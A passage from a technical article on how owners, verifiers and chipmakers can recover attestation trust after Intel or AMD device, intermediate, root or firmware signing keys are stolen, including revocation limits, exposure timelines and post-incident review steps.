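Revocation also leaves the server's owner with a machine that fails attestation. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports and how long they take. Elod worried about second-hand processors, because a thief could extract a key months or years before the buyer installs the server. The post had no replies as of 29 November 2025.

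Intel's documentation for multi-processor servers answers part of the question. The processors in such a server generate random platform keys when they first start together, and the server derives its device key from them. The owner can therefore get a new device key:

1. The owner moves any data that enclaves have encrypted on the server's disk. The keys for that data depend on the platform keys, so the enclaves probably could not read it after a reset.
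2. The owner chooses a factory reset in the BIOS settings, which deletes the stored platform keys.
3. When the server restarts, its processors generate new platform keys and a manifest, a signed description of the machine.
4. The owner sends the manifest to Intel's registration service, which checks that each processor is genuine and can then issue a new device certificate.

The thief's copy of the key matches only the old device certificate, which Intel still has to revoke. Each processor also has its own registration certificate. If Intel revoked the processors instead of the old device certificate, the owner could not re-register the server, because Intel's certificate service rejects any server that contains a revoked processor.

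The reset does not change the hardware key in each processor's fuses. The processors use those hardware keys to encrypt the platform keys for storage. An attacker who had extracted a hardware key could presumably decrypt the new platform keys too, if he could copy them from the server's flash memory.

Single-processor servers derive the device key from the fuses, so a reset would not replace it. They get a new device key when Intel releases microcode with a higher security version number. A thief who has the secret in the fuses can calculate the new key, but the old device key alone isn't enough.

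Revoking a single device key is harder on AMD's chips. Revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so its list seems unable to single out one chip. The list is probably meant for revoking intermediate certificates, which each have their own serial number.

AMD could stop issuing certificates for the stolen chip, because its key server generates each one on request. But the thief could keep using a certificate he had already downloaded, which is valid for seven years. To stop him sooner, each verifier would itself have to block the chip's identifier. Requiring a newer firmware version would also stop him if he had only the device key for the old one.

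### When a higher version number is enough

Security version numbers protect well against an ordinary firmware bug, because the old firmware can't compute the patched chip's device key. AMD's first enclaves lacked this protection because their device key never changed, as Shen and Qin explain. An attacker could install old firmware, extract the key, and sign reports as any version.

Intel calls the whole process a TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that an enclave depends on). The recovery is deliberately slow. Intel normally supplies the updated data to verifiers six to eight weeks after disclosing a problem, although a customer can ask for it on the day of disclosure. For example, Intel started recovery number 20 on 12 August 2025 for customers who had asked for early data. On the usual schedule, the others would have received theirs between 23 September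 and 7 October.

The delay gives owners time to install patches before verifiers reject their servers. Customers can extend it by keeping the old data until it expires, or by setting Intel's verification software to accept expired data. For multi-processor servers, Intel's service won't issue a certificate for the new version until it has an updated manifest.

Attackers can also use this time. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, also known as SGX.fail, studied systems that relied on SGX in 2022. It found that Secret Network was exposed to processor flaws disclosed on 9 August of that year, and that an attacker could use them to extract the network's master key.

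A higher version number helps only if the attacker can't sign as the new version.

| What the attacker has | Can he sign as the new version? |
|---|---|
| A way to exploit the old firmware | No, because the old firmware can't compute the new device key |
| One device key for the old version | No, unless he extracts the new key as well |
| A Milan chip's root seed | Yes, because he can compute that chip's device key for every version |
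| An intermediate or root key | Yes, because he can put any version number in a certificate |
| AMD's firmware signing key | Yes, because he can put the new number on his own firmware |

Patching can't restore trust in a chip whose root seed has leaked. Positive Technologies reaches the same conclusion about the root secrets of Intel's Management Engine.

### An intermediate key

If someone steals an Intel intermediate key, Intel can repair the damage without changing any chips, because the theft does not expose the device keys inside them. Intel would use its root key to certify a new intermediate key and to sign a revocation list that includes the old one. It would then have to recertify every genuine server under the new key.

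Intel would have to choose between revoking the old intermediate certificate immediately and waiting until most servers had new certificates. Immediate revocation would make every genuine server below the old certificate fail attestation until its operator fetched a new one. Waiting would let the thief keep forging identities for machines that don't exist. The operator of a key broker for valuable AI models might prefer immediate revocation, while a hospital that needed its analysis service every day might not.

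The thief can backdate forged certificates, so verifiers couldn't solve the problem by accepting only certificates dated before the theft. Intel would have to reissue certificates from its records of genuine processors. It has discarded the platform keys it would need for some multi-processor servers, so under its current procedure, the owners of those servers would have to send their manifests again.

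Waiting for the stolen key's certificate to expire would take too long. Intel's intermediate certificates last about 15 years and AMD's last 25.

AMD could change intermediate keys with less preparation, since its server makes chip certificates on request. Cloud companies that had saved copies of the old certificates would have to download new ones. In each product line, AMD uses a separate intermediate key to sign certificates for the VLEK, the signing key it offers to cloud companies. Machines that use a VLEK could therefore still pass attestation if the ordinary intermediate key were stolen.

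Intel has already replaced one certificate directly below its root, the one for its version-data key. A customer called jun_kimura_dc pointed out on Intel's forum that it would expire on 21 May 2025, seven years after Intel issued it. The customer's service kept working after the replacement, and verifiers needed only the root certificate they already had to check the new one. After a theft, verifiers would also need a new revocation list from the root, because the old certificate could still be years from expiring.

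### The root key

Verifiers can't rely on the revocation list to learn that the root key was stolen, because that key signs the list. Suppose Intel publishes list number 51, which revokes an intermediate certificate the thief created. The thief can sign list number 52 without that entry. Verification software usually treats a higher number as more recent, so it might replace Intel's list with the thief's.

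A message signed with a key that said only "stop trusting this key" would be believable whoever sent it, because a thief's signature would also prove the theft. But the verifier has to receive the message and remember it permanently, and a dishonest cloud company that delivers the revocation lists could withhold it. Ordinary verification software also doesn't check revocation lists for the root, because it assumes the root is good.

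The chipmaker therefore has to get a new root certificate to verifiers in a way that doesn't depend on the stolen key. The developer of each verification program would have to release an update that contains the new certificate and is signed with the developer's own key. Customers would have to install the update wherever they check reports, including in key brokers and hosted attestation services. Customers who wrote their own verifiers would have to change them themselves.

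The update has to remove the old root as well as add the new one, because a verifier that accepted both would still accept the thief's certificates. But if customers removed the old root before the chipmaker had certified genuine machines under the new one, those machines would fail verification.

The thief could also try to pass off his own root certificate as the replacement. Intel already publishes a fingerprint (a hash) of its root certificate on the page where customers download the certificate. After a theft, customers should compare the new fingerprint with copies from several independent sources.

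To restore attestation alone, the chipmaker would not need to replace any chips. It could create a new root and issue new certificates for the device keys already inside them. It would first have to check that the thief had not added entries to its manufacturing records, then use those records to decide which keys to certify.

Most AMD product lines have their own root, but Siena processors share Genoa's, so both lines would need a new root if that one were stolen. AMD says that the root's public key is "bound to each device", so issuing new certificates would not change the key in the chip. On the older generations where that key also approves firmware, the thief could still sign firmware after verifiers had switched to a new root.

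### The firmware signing key

To recover from the theft of a firmware signing key, the chipmaker has to make each chip accept a new key and reject the stolen one. It would also sign new firmware with the new key, computer makers would include that firmware in their updates, and owners would install it.

Shen and Qin found that AMD's Milan chips check the firmware's public key against a hash stored in the ROM, so AMD can't replace that hash with an update.

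But Milan also has fuses that can hold the hash of a custom public key. If they contain a hash, the ROM code uses it instead of its own. BadFuse used this feature to make a chip trust the researchers' key. AMD could perhaps repair chips the same way, by releasing firmware, signed with the old key, that burns the hash of a new AMD key into the fuses. The chip should then reject the thief's firmware.

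This would work only if AMD's update arrived before the thief's firmware and the server's owner agreed to install it. A thief who ran the server could burn in his own key first. A dishonest cloud company could refuse the update.

Shen and Qin also found fuses for revoking three numbered keys and the custom key. Each setting has three copies, so one faulty fuse doesn't change the result. AMD evidently planned for some kind of key revocation. But revoking a key is useful only if the chip will accept another, and the researchers describe just one AMD hash in the ROM. They don't report testing the revocation fuses.

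Even if the repair worked, a remote customer would have trouble confirming it. Milan's device keys don't depend on which public key the server used to check its firmware, so a repaired server and one running the thief's firmware could produce the same device key and report.

A future chip could avoid this by mixing the firmware public key into the derivation of its device keys, as Shen and Qin suggest. A chip that switched to AMD's new public key would then get new device keys, which firmware signed with the stolen key could not compute. Verifiers could then accept only the new device keys.

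The hospital would probably have to stop accepting any Milan chip from a cloud company it didn't trust. The thief may already have taken root seeds from some of the chips, and AMD would have no reliable way to tell which. New firmware keys would not stop him from using those seeds.

An organisation that runs its own servers has an easier task, because it doesn't need to defend itself against the operator. It could write official firmware directly to the flash memory and restrict who can change it. AMD gave similar advice about MilanLaunchy for people who don't use its enclaves.

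The answer for Milan may not hold for other chips. Before promising a repair for an Intel, NVIDIA or newer AMD chip, an investigator needs to know whether that model accepts a second public key, whether it has room for a new one, and whether a thief with the old key could install one first. Replacing the key also wouldn't change the signature algorithm. Milan's ROM code checks RSA signatures, an older type that a large quantum computer could break. A new hash in the fuses would change which RSA key the chip trusts, but the ROM code still couldn't check a quantum-resistant signature.

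### How long the exposure lasts

Suppose a thief copies an Intel device key on day 0, Intel discovers the theft on day 60, and it publishes a new revocation list on day 62. Intel says its verification data commonly expires after 30 days. A verifier that downloaded the old list just before the new one appeared could therefore keep using it until day 92.

| Day | What happens | Which verifiers still accept the key |
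|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thief copies the key | All that accept that type of server |
| 60 | Intel discovers the theft | The same |
| 62 | Intel publishes the new list | Those with an older list |
| 92 | The last older list expires | Those that accept expired lists or never check them |

The exposure lasts

$60 + 2 + 30 = 92$ days.

If the verifier refreshed its list every day, the exposure would end on day 63. If Intel discovered the theft after a week but the verifier still kept lists for 30 days, it would last 39 days. With both improvements, it would last 10 days.

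A dishonest cloud company that supplies the revocation list along with the attestation report could choose the oldest list that has not expired, making the full 30 days more likely. A verifier can prevent this by downloading its own copy of the list.

For AMD, the delay depends more on the verifier's settings. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a commercial verifier that, by default, discards a saved revocation list after 24 hours and rejects every report if it has no current list. It accepts only lists signed by AMD's root key, and rejects any with a lower number than the one it already has. In the example above, it would have discarded its old list by day 63. But an administrator can turn off the 24-hour limit for a verifier without internet access, or suspend revocation checks in an emergency.

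The 30-day figure may not apply to a stolen intermediate key, because the root key signs the list that revokes it. Intel's certificate specification doesn't set a lifetime for that list. Companies often keep root keys offline and use them rarely, so the list could last much longer than 30 days. If it lasted a year, a verifier could keep accepting the stolen intermediate key until day 427. Customers can check when the list expires by reading the next-update date in their saved copy.

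If the root key were stolen, waiting for certificates to expire would take too long. Each verifier would remain exposed until somebody removed the old root certificate from it.

### What to review afterwards

The review should cover the whole period from the theft until each verifier stopped accepting the key. If investigators don't know when the theft happened, they should start from the last date they have good reason to think the key was safe. For a device key in a second-hand server, that date may be before the current owner bought the server.

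Saved attestation reports make the review much easier. If the thief had one device key, the verifier can search for reports with that server's certificate. It may not be able to tell forged reports from the server's real ones, so it should treat every secret released to that certificate as exposed unless other records show where the secret went. If the thief had an intermediate or root key, the chipmaker can compare the saved certificates with its own records to find machines it never certified.

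The customer then needs to deal with everything it released or accepted because of those reports:

- Replace passwords, access tokens and private keys that it sent to the enclaves, and revoke any certificates that depend on them.
- Replace the data keys that a key broker released, and delete the old ones. This protects future data, but it can't recall model weights that somebody has already decrypted.
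- Replace any master key that enclaves shared with new machines. The thief can still read old data that he copied while the previous key was in use.
- Treat records sent to the enclaves as possibly disclosed. For the hospital, this could mean notifying patients and regulators.
- Repeat important calculations on machines that are still trustworthy, because a false enclave may have returned false results.
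- Remove machines that joined an approved list on the strength of an attestation report, and enrol them again using evidence that the thief could not have forged.

After a firmware signing key is stolen, the organisation also has to examine the firmware on every affected machine. It should read the flash memory with separate equipment, because hostile firmware could return the expected hash if the machine checked itself. It should then compare the contents with a trusted copy of the official release. A clean result wouldn't rule out an earlier infection, since the thief could have restored the official firmware after copying the chip's secrets.
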